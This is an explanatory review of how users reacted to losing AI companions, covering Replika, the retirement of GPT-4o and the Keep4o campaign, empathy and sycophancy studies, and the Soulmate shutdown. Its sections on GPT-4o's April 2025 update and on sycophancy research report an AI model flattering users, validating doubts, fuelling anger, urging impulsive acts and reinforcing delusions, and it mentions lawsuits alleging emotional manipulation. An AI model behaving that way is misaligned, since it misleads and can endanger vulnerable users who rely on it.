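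The researchers then used each person's earlier activity to estimate a propensity score, the probability that the person belonged to the Replika group. The estimate was based on how often people posted, which words they used, and how much of their language suggested loneliness, depression, anxiety, stress, suicidal thoughts or grief. The researchers sorted people into bands with similar scores and compared Replika users only with others in the same band, so someone who already sounded lonely was compared mostly with people who sounded about as lonely. After matching, the groups differed by at most 0.23 standard deviations on any of these characteristics, just under the usual limit of 0.25.

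The table shows how the Replika users' language differed, on average, from that of each matched group. An asterisk marks differences that were not statistically significant.

| Type of language | Compared with chatbot forums | Compared with voice-assistant forums | Compared with other Reddit users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | +91% | +106% | +63% |
| Suicidal thoughts | +52% | +28% | +38% |
| Depression | +6% | −5%* | +15% |
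| Stress | +2%* | −1%* | +10% |
| Anxiety | +2%* | −20% | +10%* |
| Focus on other people | +10% | +13% | +13% |

The increases in loneliness and suicidal language are the most worrying, and they appear in comparisons with all three groups. The results for depression, stress and anxiety vary by comparison group. Replika users also wrote more about relationships (last row), which is arguably good news.

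The large percentages partly reflect how rarely most people write about loneliness or suicide. The researchers also ran a difference-in-differences analysis, in which they estimated the extra loneliness at 0.44 to 0.58 and the extra suicidal language at 0.61 to 1.39. Their method of measurement implies that these are percentage points of a person's posts. If so, the extra loneliness amounts to roughly one additional lonely post in every 200. They also found increases in depression and stress relative to all three comparison groups.

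The study also reports stronger expression of grief, but it measured this by scoring how pleasant and how intense people's grief-related words were, so a higher score does not necessarily mean that someone is mourning more.

Interviews with 18 AI companion users suggest how people could feel both more comforted and more lonely. One man used a chatbot to rehearse a difficult conversation with a friend. Another participant no longer saw the need for friends because "Replika is enough for me", and described trying to put human relationships first but ending up alone in bed, chatting. Talayeh Aledavood, one of the researchers, says in Aalto University's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* that the chatbots' unfailing support makes human relationships seem more demanding. "Over time, people stop reaching out," she says.

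But the cause could also lie outside the app. Participants often said they had turned to a companion during a period of loneliness, grief or heartbreak. Someone whose partner leaves in March might download Replika in April and write lonely posts all summer, and matching on the previous year's posts would not reveal the breakup. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot rule out such events. They also collected people's entire Reddit timelines, and anyone who joins a Replika forum will probably write more about loneliness because people there discuss it.

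Many Replika users probably started using the app at a bad time in their lives, and some may have grown lonelier while using it. Either could have made the update hurt more, but neither explains why the mood on the forum changed so suddenly.

The Aalto study cannot show how much the update contributed, because it measures time from each person's first forum post and not from February 2023. Someone like Butterworth could have had a companion for three years before posting about it, so the "before" year would already include the relationship. The researchers also found their Replika users through posts written from January 2023 onwards, so some of them may have first come to the forum to complain about the removal. Those people would have first posted at almost the same time as the removal, and the study would count their distress about it as an effect of using a companion. Splitting the sample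 by date would help. If people who first posted in 2024 showed the same rise in loneliness, the removal of erotic roleplay could hardly be the main reason for it.

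## ChatGPT, 2025 to 2026: the replacement and retirement of GPT-4o

Replika's users could blame a filter for coming between them and their companion, but ChatGPT's users lost the whole model when OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and removed GPT-4o. GPT-4o had been ChatGPT's default model since 13 May 2024. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) puts its time as the default at 451 days, longer than that of any other model except ChatGPT's first.

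Many people liked GPT-4o for its manner. Users described it as relaxed, fond of emojis and quick to pick up on what they had left unsaid, according to 量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), a Chinese article about the campaign to save the model. That warmth could also become harmful flattery, as in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o praise almost anything, including plainly dangerous decisions. OpenAI withdrew the update a few days later.

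### Removal and return

During the launch broadcast for GPT-5, OpenAI had GPT-4o write its own eulogy. Some users soon wrote sincere eulogies of their own. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, quotes one that begins "Rest in latent space, my love", and recalls a student who told OpenAI that GPT-5 was "wearing the skin of my dead friend", which clearly expresses a perceived change of identity.

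Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, relented almost immediately. He said Plus subscribers could keep choosing GPT-4o, and that OpenAI would monitor their usage before deciding how long to keep it. The model came back within days, but only for paying subscribers, as The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) notes. Altman also promised "plenty of notice" before any later retirement, according to TechBriefly's *OpenAI to retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT next month* (2026).

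The Harvard study found that the share of negative posts in the ChatGPT community rose from 20 to 33 percent, but paying users had GPT-4o back for most of the 30 days it covered after the launch. Replika's users had no such relief during the 30 days the study covered for them, which may be one more reason the mood in their forum worsened more.

### Sensitive conversations go to another model

On 2 September 2025, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT could pass some sensitive conversations to a reasoning model, which works through a problem before answering, even if the user had picked a different model. Later that month, users noticed that GPT-4o's replies changed when they wrote about their feelings. On 27 September, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed that the system might switch models mid-chat when the conversation turned to "sensitive and emotional topics".

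Suppose Ines's companion Wren had run on GPT-4o. Ines could have joked with Wren about the museum as usual, then written that she felt hopeless and received an answer in a different voice when she most wanted the familiar one. Campaigners started a new petition asking OpenAI to stop passing off another model as GPT-4o.

OpenAI had a serious reason for the switch. Families began suing the company in August 2025, and seven more lawsuits in November alleged that GPT-4o manipulated users' emotions over long conversations. If the reasoning model did handle crises better, the switch may have been most likely to protect the people it upset most. But a safer answer helps only if the person keeps reading, and someone who feels that a stranger has interrupted may close the app.

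The campaigners also faced some open contempt. In November 2025, a member of OpenAI's technical staff known as roon called GPT-4o "insufficiently aligned" in a post on X and hoped it would die soon. Wu notes that roon later deleted the post.

### Two weeks' notice

On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February. Altman had promised "plenty of notice", but the announcement came 15 days before the removal. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record longer notice periods for two retirements later that year, 30 days for GPT-4.5 and 90 days for o3.

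OpenAI said it had brought GPT-4o back in 2025 because some paying users needed more time to move projects such as creative work, and preferred the model's style and warmth. The company now considered its newer models warm enough, and users could adjust their tone. It acknowledged that losing GPT-4o would be "frustrating" for some people. The announcement did not mention companionship or grief.

OpenAI also said that only 0.1 percent of users still chose GPT-4o each day. For every 100 million people who use ChatGPT in a day, that would be 100,000. A petition that began on 2 February objected that free users could not choose GPT-4o, and that ChatGPT kept switching everyone else to GPT-5, so they had to switch back by hand. Leaving out free users would raise the percentage considerably. If, say, 5 percent of users had a plan that included GPT-4o, 0.1 percent of all users would be 2 percent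 of those who could choose it. Either share is small enough that OpenAI would have had a reasonable case for retiring the model. But popularity is a poor measure of how much a retirement hurts, since the few who took the trouble to select an old model every day were probably the most attached to it.

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on the announced date. Users kept their old conversations, and OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* explains that newer models took them over. As with Replika, something that looked like the companion was still there. A user could scroll through a year of the companion's replies, type a new message and have a newer model answer it.

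On 28 February, about thirty people held a vigil outside OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco. They brought placards and several hundred paper cranes, and put up messages from users about how GPT-4o had helped them in daily life.

### GPT-4o outside ChatGPT

Some access to GPT-4o continued after February. OpenAI kept several versions of the model in its application programming interface (API), a pay-per-use service that lets developers connect their own software to its models. Some organisations also kept GPT-4o for a few more weeks in their custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT with their own instructions.

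| Way of using GPT-4o | End of access |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chats in ChatGPT | 13 February 2026 |
| API, "chatgpt-4o-latest" | 17 February 2026 |
| Custom GPTs of business, enterprise and education customers | 3 April 2026 |
| API, version of 13 May 2024 | 23 October 2026 |
| API, versions of 6 August and 20 November 2024 | 14 January 2027 (planned) |

In February 2026, developers lost API access to one version of GPT-4o, "chatgpt-4o-latest", though VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan-favorite GPT-4o model in February 2026* suggests they lost the model entirely. That version was the one that mattered to people with companions, because from March 2025 it had given developers the version then running in ChatGPT. OpenAI had said it planned to bring its improvements to a permanent, dated version, but Wu found that it still had not done so by August 2026. The newest dated version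 was from November 2024.

A user who moved a companion to the API after 17 February got an earlier version of GPT-4o than the one they had been talking to in 2025. They also had to find or write suitable software and supply the companion's instructions and memories themselves. Some people may have been happy with the result, but others must have found the companion familiar but less close than before.

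OpenAI plans to shut down the last two dated versions of GPT-4o on 14 January 2027. It notified developers on 14 October 2026, three months ahead. On the page carrying the notice, OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models, unless safety or legal compliance requires a faster timetable, and it gives no reason for the shorter period. It also says some developers may be able to arrange dedicated capacity after a shutdown, but this is hardly a realistic option for one person with a companion.

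### What the first protesters wrote

Users who wanted GPT-4o back campaigned on X under the hashtag #keep4o, and the campaign became known as Keep4o. Lai collected 1,482 English posts with this hashtag, including replies, from 381 accounts. The posts date from 6 to 14 August 2025, a period that covers both GPT-4o's removal and its return. Two people read and coded every post.

About 27 percent of the posts expressed relational attachment, treating GPT-4o as a friend, partner or source of comfort. About 13 percent expressed reliance on the model as a tool, which Lai calls instrumental dependency. About 6 percent expressed both, and most expressed neither.

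Lai's more detailed counts suggest a wider gap. Only 55 posts, or 3.7 percent, received the code for productivity and automation. The 13 percent seems to consist mainly of posts coded "personal relevance", which covers feeling validated and understood by the chatbot and seems to have little to do with work habits. The 27 percent seems to leave out the code for seeing the chatbot as more than a tool, since that code alone applied to 33 percent of posts. Including it would raise the share for attachment to about 35 percent or more.

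Some users were attached to GPT-4o itself. One wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." This user would have considered Rui gone even if ChatGPT had kept his name, instructions and memories. Others had built their work around the model. A creative professional called it a partner in the business and described its sudden removal as a huge blow. The word "partner" makes it hard to separate work from companionship even in this case.

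Lai also asked what turned private grievances into a protest about rights. Lai searched the posts by computer for phrases about losing a choice, such as "no option" or "forced", and for the language of rights, such as "democracy" or "user control". Of the posts that mentioned a loss of choice, 27.7 percent also used the language of rights, compared with 14.9 percent of the others. The two groups did not clearly differ in how often they expressed grief or betrayal. Lai sees this as consistent with reactance, the psychological theory that people who feel their freedom is threatened will try to restore it.

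This is plausible, but the evidence is thin. The strongest result comes from only 31 posts with coercive words like "forced", of which 16 (51.6 percent) also used rights language. Among 41 posts that described a loss of choice explicitly but in milder terms, the share was 14.6 percent, no higher than usual. Coercive language and rights language are also close in meaning. Lai gives "removed without consent" as an example of the first and "consent" as an example of the second, so part of the link may just reflect this overlap.

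The phrase search also missed most of the relevant posts. Its published error rates imply that human readers found an explicit loss of choice in about 340 posts, or 23 percent, and that the search caught only about one in eight of these. Anger about choice was therefore common, whether or not it turned the complaints into a movement.

### What the campaign wanted later

Wu, an independent researcher, followed the hashtag for much longer, from August 2025 to the end of March 2026, and collected 61,846 original posts in 38 languages from 6,270 accounts. Posting spiked when OpenAI first removed the model and was highest around its final retirement. Wu had GPT-4o mini, a smaller model in the same family as GPT-4o, sort the posts by theme, reason and demand, and set aside the 7 percent that were too short or unclear to classify.

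The most common theme in the remaining posts with the hashtag, at 15.3 percent, was how OpenAI had handled the controversy and whether users could trust it. Experiences with GPT-4o, including companionship and loss, accounted for 14.9 percent, and the campaign itself, including petitions, for another 10.9 percent. Only 2.3 percent of the posts discussed alternatives.

About 40 percent of the posts gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o or for objecting to the changes. A post could have up to two reasons.

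| Reason | Share of posts that gave a reason |
|---|---|
| Trust, emotional support or a continuing relationship | 36.7% |
| Conversational style and quality of replies | 30.6% |
| Users' rights and the legitimacy of the decision | 29.3% |
| No equivalent replacement | 28.2% |
| Wider public or ethical value | 25.2% |
| Personalised help and a history of working together | 11.4% |

The categories overlap. Of the posts that mentioned personalised help or a history of working together, 63 percent also mentioned trust or a relationship. Someone who has spent many evenings writing a novel with GPT-4o may not know whether they miss a tool or a friend.

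Nearly half of the posts contained a demand. In 46.3 percent of these, users wanted OpenAI to explain itself or take responsibility, and in 42.1 percent they wanted access to GPT-4o. In about a fifth, they objected to interference with the model's behaviour, such as the switching of sensitive chats to another model, and in another fifth they asked for more control over which model they used. They asked for compensation or other specific redress in only 1.1 percent. The rarity of such requests fits grief better than disappointment, but it would also be expected from people who had paid a modest subscription and could cancel it.

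The exact percentages are provisional. Wu has so far checked the coding of reasons, but not of themes or demands. In a sample of 200 posts, one person's coding of reasons agreed moderately to well with the majority coding from five AI models.

### Who uses a campaign's hashtag

People who post "Keep 4o" mostly agree with the demand, so a search for the hashtag will find few users who preferred GPT-5 or didn't notice the change. It will also miss anyone who was sad about GPT-4o and told nobody.

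Sampling posts by hashtag can also distort the mix of complaints among people who were upset. Suppose a retirement upsets 1,000 users, and 900 have lost a useful way of working while 100 are grieving. If 1 percent of the first group and 20 percent of the second post under the hashtag, there will be 9 posts about work and 20 about grief. A researcher would find grief in 69 percent of the posts, although only 10 percent of the upset users were grieving. The sample could also understate grief if mourners keep quiet because they expect ridicule. In Wu's sample, 13 percent of the posts with a demand contained an objection to how others portrayed GPT-4o's users, for instance as addicted or delusional.

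A few prolific people can shift the figures further. In Lai's sample, the ten most active accounts wrote 28 percent of the posts, and one account wrote 79 posts, while more than half of the accounts posted only once. The accounts Wu studied averaged almost ten posts each.

The reasons campaigners give may also differ from their motives. Someone who misses a companion may write about users' rights because that sounds more respectable, and someone else may play up their grief because it gets attention. Wu therefore treats the reasons only as what people said in public.

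### Japanese and English posts

In *The GPT-4o Shock*, Naito (2025) compared reactions in Japanese and English during the first two days, 8 and 9 August 2025. The sample was small, with 74 Japanese posts and 76 English posts, over 90 percent of them from X. Naito searched for terms like "4o" and "gpt4o", which people might use without joining a campaign, and assigned each post to one category.

Emotional attachment was the main subject of 78 percent of the Japanese posts and 38 percent of the English ones. The English posts more often contained insults or criticism of OpenAI's conduct, and nearly a third of them fell into a leftover category that included many memes and in-jokes.

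Naito explains this with a theory from cross-cultural psychology that people in Japan tend to see themselves more in terms of their relationships, and people in Western countries more as independent individuals. The study did not measure how anyone saw themselves, and simpler explanations are possible. Japanese and English speakers may use X differently, or the Japanese users who posted in the first two days may have been unusually devoted to GPT-4o. English is also spoken in many countries.

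Naito's rule was to put ambiguous posts in the more emotional category. This probably widened the gap, because posts with an ambiguous emotional tone were more common in Japanese. But Naito's codes differed from those of the AI model used as second coder on only 27 of the 150 posts, and many of those differences involved English sarcasm, so the rule is unlikely to explain the whole gap. The result is a good reason not to treat English posts as typical of reactions worldwide, but much weaker evidence that Japanese users in general were more attached to GPT-4o.

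### Asking for the weights

People were still campaigning for GPT-4o in October 2026, almost eight months after OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT. On 7 October a supporter called BlueBeba proposed that OpenAI release the model's weights, the numbers produced by training that determine how it responds. Anyone with the weights and a powerful enough computer could run GPT-4o without OpenAI. BlueBeba did not ask for the training data or methods, and compared the request to asking for a cooked dish without the recipe.

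The petition of 2 February had already asked for the weights under a licence for non-commercial research. In late July, a coalition led by an Austrian digital rights organisation had asked for an open licence that would also allow commercial use. The coalition particularly wanted the March 2025 version, which users of the dated API versions could not get. It asked OpenAI to promise publicly not to delete that version if the company would not release it.

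In support of releasing the weights, the coalition pointed out that OpenAI's August 2024 safety report had rated GPT-4o as low risk for cyberattacks, biological threats and acting autonomously. Those ratings do not address the emotional harm to users alleged in the lawsuits, and they were published months before the version the coalition wants. OpenAI also could not recall a released copy that turned out to be harming someone. A promise to keep the weights would avoid these problems, but grieving users could only hope that the model would return.

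量子位 reports that OpenAI had not responded by 11 October. On that date, the main petition to keep GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which dates from April 2025, had 23,930 signatures, and the February petition for the model's weights had 472. The gap suggests that most supporters wanted their companion or tool back in ChatGPT and were less interested in weights they would have to run themselves. The February petition also had much less time to collect signatures.

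### The next models to go

OpenAI retired GPT-5.5 from ChatGPT on 14 October 2026, less than six months after its launch. 新智元's *永别了，GPT-5.5* (2026), a Chinese article whose title means "Farewell forever, GPT-5.5", is mostly about money and work. It warns that forcing users to switch could raise their costs, because newer models use more computation on each answer, and that coding tools and automated processes built on GPT-5.5 would stop working. These complaints are consistent with how OpenAI had presented GPT-5.5, as a model for getting hard work done.

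OpenAI had suggested GPT-5.6 Sol as one of two replacements for GPT-5.5. In November it announced that it would also retire GPT-5.6, on 23 December, so anyone who switched to it the day GPT-5.5 closed would have ten weeks with the new model. In *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6*, Blake (2026) reports that fans called GPT-5.6's successor, GPT-6.2, inferior and the change "painful". Qué!'s *OpenAI jubila GPT-5.6 y pone a GPT-6.2 Sol por defecto* (2026) also describes users protesting on X about losing their favourite model.

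A complaint that the replacement is worse sounds more like disappointment than mourning, although Blake's headline describes fans who "mourn". People can also have a favourite model without having a companion. Nobody knows yet whether people will still be campaigning for GPT-5.6 eight months after it is retired.

### Grief, work or choice?

The three studies of posts about GPT-4o each have categories that roughly correspond to grief, lost work habits and anger at losing a choice.

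| Sample | Attachment or loss | Work or habits | Choice, rights or company conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lai, all posts | 27% (perhaps 35% or more) | 4% | 23% |
| Wu, posts that gave a reason | 37% | 11% | 29% |
| Naito, English | 38% | 7% | 8% |
| Naito, Japanese | 78% | 4% | 1% |

The rows are not strictly comparable, because Lai and Wu allowed a post to count in more than one column and Naito did not. The first column also covers more than grief, since it includes people who praised GPT-4o's emotional support without saying they had lost anyone.

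Even so, attachment ranks first in every row, and work accounts for little in any of them. The samples probably understate how much work mattered, because a programmer who loses a convenient tool can usually find another and has little reason to join a campaign for months. Some of the people who praised GPT-4o's style or saw no equivalent replacement, two of the most common reasons in Wu's sample, must also have been thinking of their work.

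A reasonable estimate is that between a quarter and two fifths of the campaigners' posts were about attachment or its loss, and nearly as many expressed anger over choice. The share of all ChatGPT users who grieved must be far smaller. The general ChatGPT forum represents them better than a campaign's hashtag, and emotionally engaged complaints made up only about 8 percent of posts there in the week after GPT-5's launch.

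Losing a choice cannot fully explain the protest. OpenAI retired GPT-4.1, o4-mini and other models on the same day as GPT-4o, which also reduced users' choice, yet its announcement singled out GPT-4o for special explanation and the people outside its headquarters had come about GPT-4o. However, more people had used GPT-4o, which had been the default for over a year. The protest did not depend on surprise either, because the hashtag was busier in February, when users had two weeks' warning, than in August, when they had almost none, although the campaign was already organised by February.

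It is also hard to tell from a single post whether a user was attached to GPT-4o or wanted a choice of models, because anyone who wanted GPT-4o back needed OpenAI to restore the option to select it. Lai quotes one post, "I want to be able to pick who I talk to," as a complaint about lost choice, but the user refers to the model as "who", which may also suggest attachment.

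## Did GPT-4o's successors become less empathetic?

Many people in the Keep4o campaign said the newer models were cold or robotic and had lost GPT-4o's empathy. In *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, Keeman and Keeman (2026) tested this complaint and found no drop in empathy. They had expected GPT-4o to score higher, so wishful thinking is unlikely to explain the result. But the models they tested were not quite the ones users were arguing about, and "empathy" may not be the best word for what users missed.

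### What Keeman and Keeman tested

A clinical psychologist wrote the user's side of 14 conversations, eight about mental health and six about companionship. The characters include a bereaved person, a lonely retiree who chats every day and someone who tries to start a romance with the chatbot. Each conversation has ten user messages, which stay the same however the chatbot replies. Keeman and Keeman ran every conversation five times with each of three models, GPT-4o, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini, and collected 2,100 replies. They included o4-mini because of a configuration error but kept its results.

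A language model then scored each reply from 1 to 10 on six scales. Empathy meant picking up on the user's emotional state, reflecting it back and treating it as valid. Crisis detection meant recognising signs of danger and responding to them. Advice safety meant avoiding harmful advice and leaving professional questions to professionals.

| Scale | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini | Significant difference? |
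|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.80 | 8.83 | No |
| Crisis detection | 8.41 | 8.93 | 9.20 | Yes |
| Advice safety | 9.70 | 9.39 | 9.28 | Yes |
| Reliability | 8.93 | 8.77 | 8.67 | Yes |
| Consistency | 9.70 | 9.66 | 9.66 | No |
| Boundary safety | 9.91 | 9.83 | 9.89 | No |

GPT-5-mini was better than GPT-4o at detecting danger, but more likely to give advice that should come from a professional. Some gaps were much larger than the average. In a scenario about a teenager with a history of self-harm, GPT-4o's score for crisis detection fell to 3.6 early in the conversation, while GPT-5-mini's never fell below 7.8. OpenAI has also reported that GPT-5 gave over 25 percent fewer "non-ideal" responses in mental health emergencies than GPT-4o.

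Keeman and Keeman's data offer little support for their suggestion that users missed GPT-4o because it was less predictable. They reason that it may occasionally have given an unusually moving reply, and that people remember such peaks better than averages. But while GPT-4o's scores varied far more than GPT-5-mini's for crisis detection, they varied only slightly more for empathy (standard deviations of 0.73 and 0.63). The empathy scores of o4-mini varied most (0.81), yet it never had a comparable following. Keeman and Keeman reply that o4-mini was mainly for developers, although OpenAI offered it in ChatGPT too. They also didn't ask any users what they remembered.

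### What the test could have missed

All three models had a median empathy score of 9 out of 10, which leaves little room for an exceptional reply to score higher. If the judge gives a 9 to any reply that names the user's feeling and offers sympathy, a competent reply and a deeply moving one will score almost the same.

The sample was large enough to detect a big drop on this scale. If the conversations are treated as independent, the averages and standard deviations imply with 95 percent confidence that GPT-5-mini's true score was between 0.13 points below GPT-4o's and 0.33 points above it. So the main doubt is whether the scale measures what users cared about.

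The scores came from EmpathyC, a commercial product of Keido Labs, which Michael Keeman founded. Keeman and Keeman disclose this and have published their scenarios, but they had not yet compared the product's scores with ratings by human experts. They also cite research in which apologetic wording alone could sway which reply AI judges rated safer.

Another problem is that Keeman and Keeman told all three models to provide emotional support and to "be warm". If GPT-4o was warmer by default, these instructions could have hidden the difference.

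They also tested an August 2024 version of GPT-4o. By May 2025, OpenAI had released five major updates to the GPT-4o in ChatGPT, focused on personality and helpfulness, and some came after that version. GPT-5-mini is smaller than the full GPT-5 that replaced GPT-4o in ChatGPT.

Finally, the chatbots had no history with the user to remember. Ten scripted messages from a stranger are a poor approximation of Ines's year with Wren, and a model that handles the script well may still respond clumsily when a user brings up an old shared joke.

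### Empathy, warmth and flattery

For Keeman and Keeman, empathy is mostly about recognising what someone feels. Warmth is closer to friendliness. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, define it as the degree to which a model's output leads people to infer good intentions, so that it seems trustworthy, friendly and sociable. Flattery is excessive praise, which researchers often study together with excessive agreement under the name sycophancy. Style, including emojis, slang and reply length, can affect how warm a chatbot seems.

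Suppose Ines tells Wren that she called the museum's exhibition dull in her interview, that the room went silent, and that the interviewers deserved it. The table shows how four replies might score.

| Wren's reply | Empathy | Warmth | Flattery |
|---|---|---|---|
| "That silence must have stung. The comment probably did count against you." | High | Medium | Low |
| "Oh, Ines, that silence must have stung. Big hug! It probably did count against you, though." | High | High | Low |
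| "Hello, lovely! So happy you're here. What shall we do tonight?" | Low | High | Low |
| "They deserved it. A museum that can't handle your brilliant honesty doesn't deserve you." | Low | High | High |

A judge scoring only empathy might give the top two replies the same mark, but Ines would easily tell them apart.

*The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) found that the more empathetic people think an AI reply is, the more sycophantic they tend to find it. Keeman and Keeman cite an earlier study in which people rated GPT-4's replies about 31 percent more empathetic than human ones, even though GPT-4's relied on flattery, emojis and generic reassurance. A model that flatters less could therefore seem less empathetic even if it recognises feelings just as well.

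### The rollback of April 2025

OpenAI had a strong reason to make GPT-4o's successor less flattering. On 24 and 25 April 2025 it released an update that made GPT-4o flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act impulsively, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* described the replies as "overly supportive but disingenuous". Late on 27 April the company changed the model's hidden instructions to limit the damage. The next day it began restoring the previous version, a process that took about 24 hours.

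OpenAI thinks several changes combined to cause the problem. One was a new training signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This kind of training uses a set of signals to rate the model's answers, then makes the model more likely to write answers like the highly rated ones. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, so the new signal probably rewarded flattery and weakened the main signal that had limited it.

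The update had done well in OpenAI's automated tests, none of which specifically tracked sycophancy. The small number of users who received it in a trial also seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway and later called that decision wrong.

People can notice a real change in a chatbot's personality that the available tests miss, so one set of empathy scores is not enough reason to dismiss GPT-4o's users. But enjoyment is not a reliable guide either, since the users in the trial liked a version that OpenAI later considered a safety concern.

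### GPT-5 flattered people less

When OpenAI launched GPT-5, it described the model as "less effusively agreeable" than GPT-4o. Gizmodo reported that flattering replies had fallen from 14.5 percent to less than 6 percent in OpenAI's tests.

Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, found a similar drop in ChatGPT itself. They held 14 conversations of 20 turns with each model, using another AI to play a user drawn to conspiracy theories, delusions or pseudoscience. Two research assistants rated the strength of each instance of overt praise or sycophancy from 1 to 3. Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, report that these ratings averaged 1.66 per reply for GPT-4o and 0.78 for GPT-5. The graders agreed only moderately, and these were not ordinary companion chats, but users could easily have felt a fall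 of more than half.

Kirgis and colleagues also repeated the conversations through the API, which is how Keeman and Keeman had tested their models. There, GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much negative behaviour, such as flattery and reinforcing delusions, as it did in ChatGPT. Klem and Peters found the opposite pattern for the later GPT-5.3. It protected users' self-image, for instance by softening deserved criticism, at a rate of 81.6 percent in ChatGPT but 63.6 percent through the API. An API test may therefore be a poor guide to how a companion behaves in the app people use, and the direction of the error is hard to predict.

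### Discouraging emotional reliance

After users complained that GPT-5 was too cold, OpenAI made it friendlier. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates GPT-5 tone to sound warmer after user feedback* reported that the model would use phrases like "good question" more often, and that internal tests found no increase in flattery.

In October 2025 OpenAI made another change that mattered more to people with companions. It trained GPT-5 to respond differently to signs of emotional reliance, such as an exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of the user's relationships, well-being or obligations. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15 percent of weekly users show possible signs of heightened attachment to ChatGPT. That would be 1.2 million of the 800 million weekly users Altman reported that month.

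The company published a sample conversation in which a user says they like talking to AI more than to real people. The chatbot thanks them and adds, "I'm here to add to the good things people give you, not replace them." A clinician may well find this reply kind, but someone who has confided in the same companion for a year could take it as a polite rejection.

Clinicians who reviewed 507 responses to emotionally reliant users found 42 percent fewer undesirable answers from the new GPT-5 than from GPT-4o. In OpenAI's automated tests, GPT-5's score for handling emotional reliance rose from 0.507 in the August version to 0.976 in the October version. OpenAI decided what counted as a good answer, so these results are strong evidence that the model's behaviour changed as intended, but weaker evidence that users were better off.

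Keeman and Keeman could not have detected this change, because their version of GPT-5-mini dates from 7 August 2025. But the change may explain a puzzling result in Kirgis and colleagues' study. Tests of GPT-5 through the API in mid-August had found roughly ten times as much negative behaviour as positive. In early October, Kirgis and colleagues used the same prompts on a model OpenAI still called GPT-5 and found roughly the reverse.

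By February 2026, some users were saying that GPT-5.2 was not on the same wavelength as GPT-4o. Fortune (2026) attributed this partly to guardrails OpenAI had added to detect possible health concerns and discourage the kind of relationship these users had formed with GPT-4o. The users were right that ChatGPT now responded differently to their attachment.

### Measuring warmth

None of these studies compares the warmth of GPT-4o and GPT-5 as they ran in ChatGPT. The closest comparison comes from Surge AI, a data-labelling company whose human evaluators slightly preferred GPT-4o. The company described GPT-4o as a "sycophantic friend" and GPT-5 as a "polite professional". Its evaluators criticised both models for sounding like a self-help pamphlet.

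Ibrahim and colleagues measured warmth by how closely a model's wording resembled the way people talk to friends or mentors rather than to strangers or examiners. They trained GPT-4o and four other models on warmer versions of existing replies, meant to keep the same content. The warmer models had error rates 7.4 percentage points higher on average, and 11.9 points higher when the user's message expressed sadness. They were also more likely to agree with users' false beliefs. Models trained to be colder did not show the same consistent loss of accuracy.

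This gives companies a good reason to be wary of warmth, but they may not have to give it up. *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (2026) found that the effects depend on the model and the task. GPT-4o mini's score on a trivia test fell from 0.732 to 0.620 when the researchers told it to be warm all the time, but it got its best score when they asked for empathy only selectively.

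In *FIGS*, Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026) tested eight recent models, scoring sycophancy separately from whether a model acknowledged what users had shared and respected their choices. By default, most of the models were often sycophantic but rarely cold. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra each failed to respond supportively in only 0.9 percent of the conversations designed to test this. Instructing the same models to put accuracy first made them noticeably colder, raising the failure rate to 25.5 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 15.5 percent for GPT-6 Astra.

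Pulipaka and colleagues also wrote instructions calling for both accuracy and proportionate warmth, which cut GPT-6 Astra's sycophancy failures from 27.4 to 8.2 percent without making it colder. They had tuned the instructions to their own scoring rules, so the benefit may be smaller elsewhere. They did not test GPT-4o or the original GPT-5, so their results don't show whether GPT-5 was colder at launch.

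Most likely, GPT-5 recognised people's feelings about as well as GPT-4o but praised them much less, and from October 2025 it also discouraged them from relying on it. The users who called it cold had probably noticed a real change, even if it was no less empathetic in the narrow sense of recognising feelings.

### Does grief need a measurable change?

People can grieve for a companion even if its replacement gets the same empathy scores, because they want that one companion back. One user quoted by Fortune wrote that every model could say "I love you" but that only GPT-4o made them feel it, so evidence that GPT-5.2 was just as empathetic would probably have done little to console that user.

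Grief also depends on what people know about a change. If OpenAI had replaced GPT-4o with a perfect imitation, some users would probably still have mourned if it announced the switch, but they would have had no reason to if it said nothing. A measurable change also doesn't always lead to grief, since someone who uses ChatGPT for spreadsheets may be glad to get less praise.

OpenAI could learn more from a blind test that randomly gives volunteers the old or the new model, with their companion's usual instructions and memories, without telling them which. If they could reliably recognise the old model, its replies must differ in some way, regardless of the empathy scores, and adjusting the new model's style might help some of them. If they could not, their grief would be just as real, but making the new model warmer would probably do little to relieve it.

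## The Soulmate shutdown and how users understand an ending

The companion app Soulmate shut down entirely in September 2023, and no other model took over its users' conversations. People who missed GPT-4o, by contrast, could ask OpenAI to bring it back, and OpenAI restored it for a while.

### A week's notice

Soulmate had only a few thousand active users by the end, according to Al-Sibai's *Lonely Redditors Heartbroken When AI "Soulmate" App Suddenly Shuts Down*, which draws on interviews by Insider. Many users had left Replika after Luka removed erotic roleplay, so some were probably losing a companion for the second time that year. The company that owned Soulmate had changed hands, and it apparently closed the app for business reasons. Fortune (2024) called the shutdown sudden, but users had about a week to prepare.

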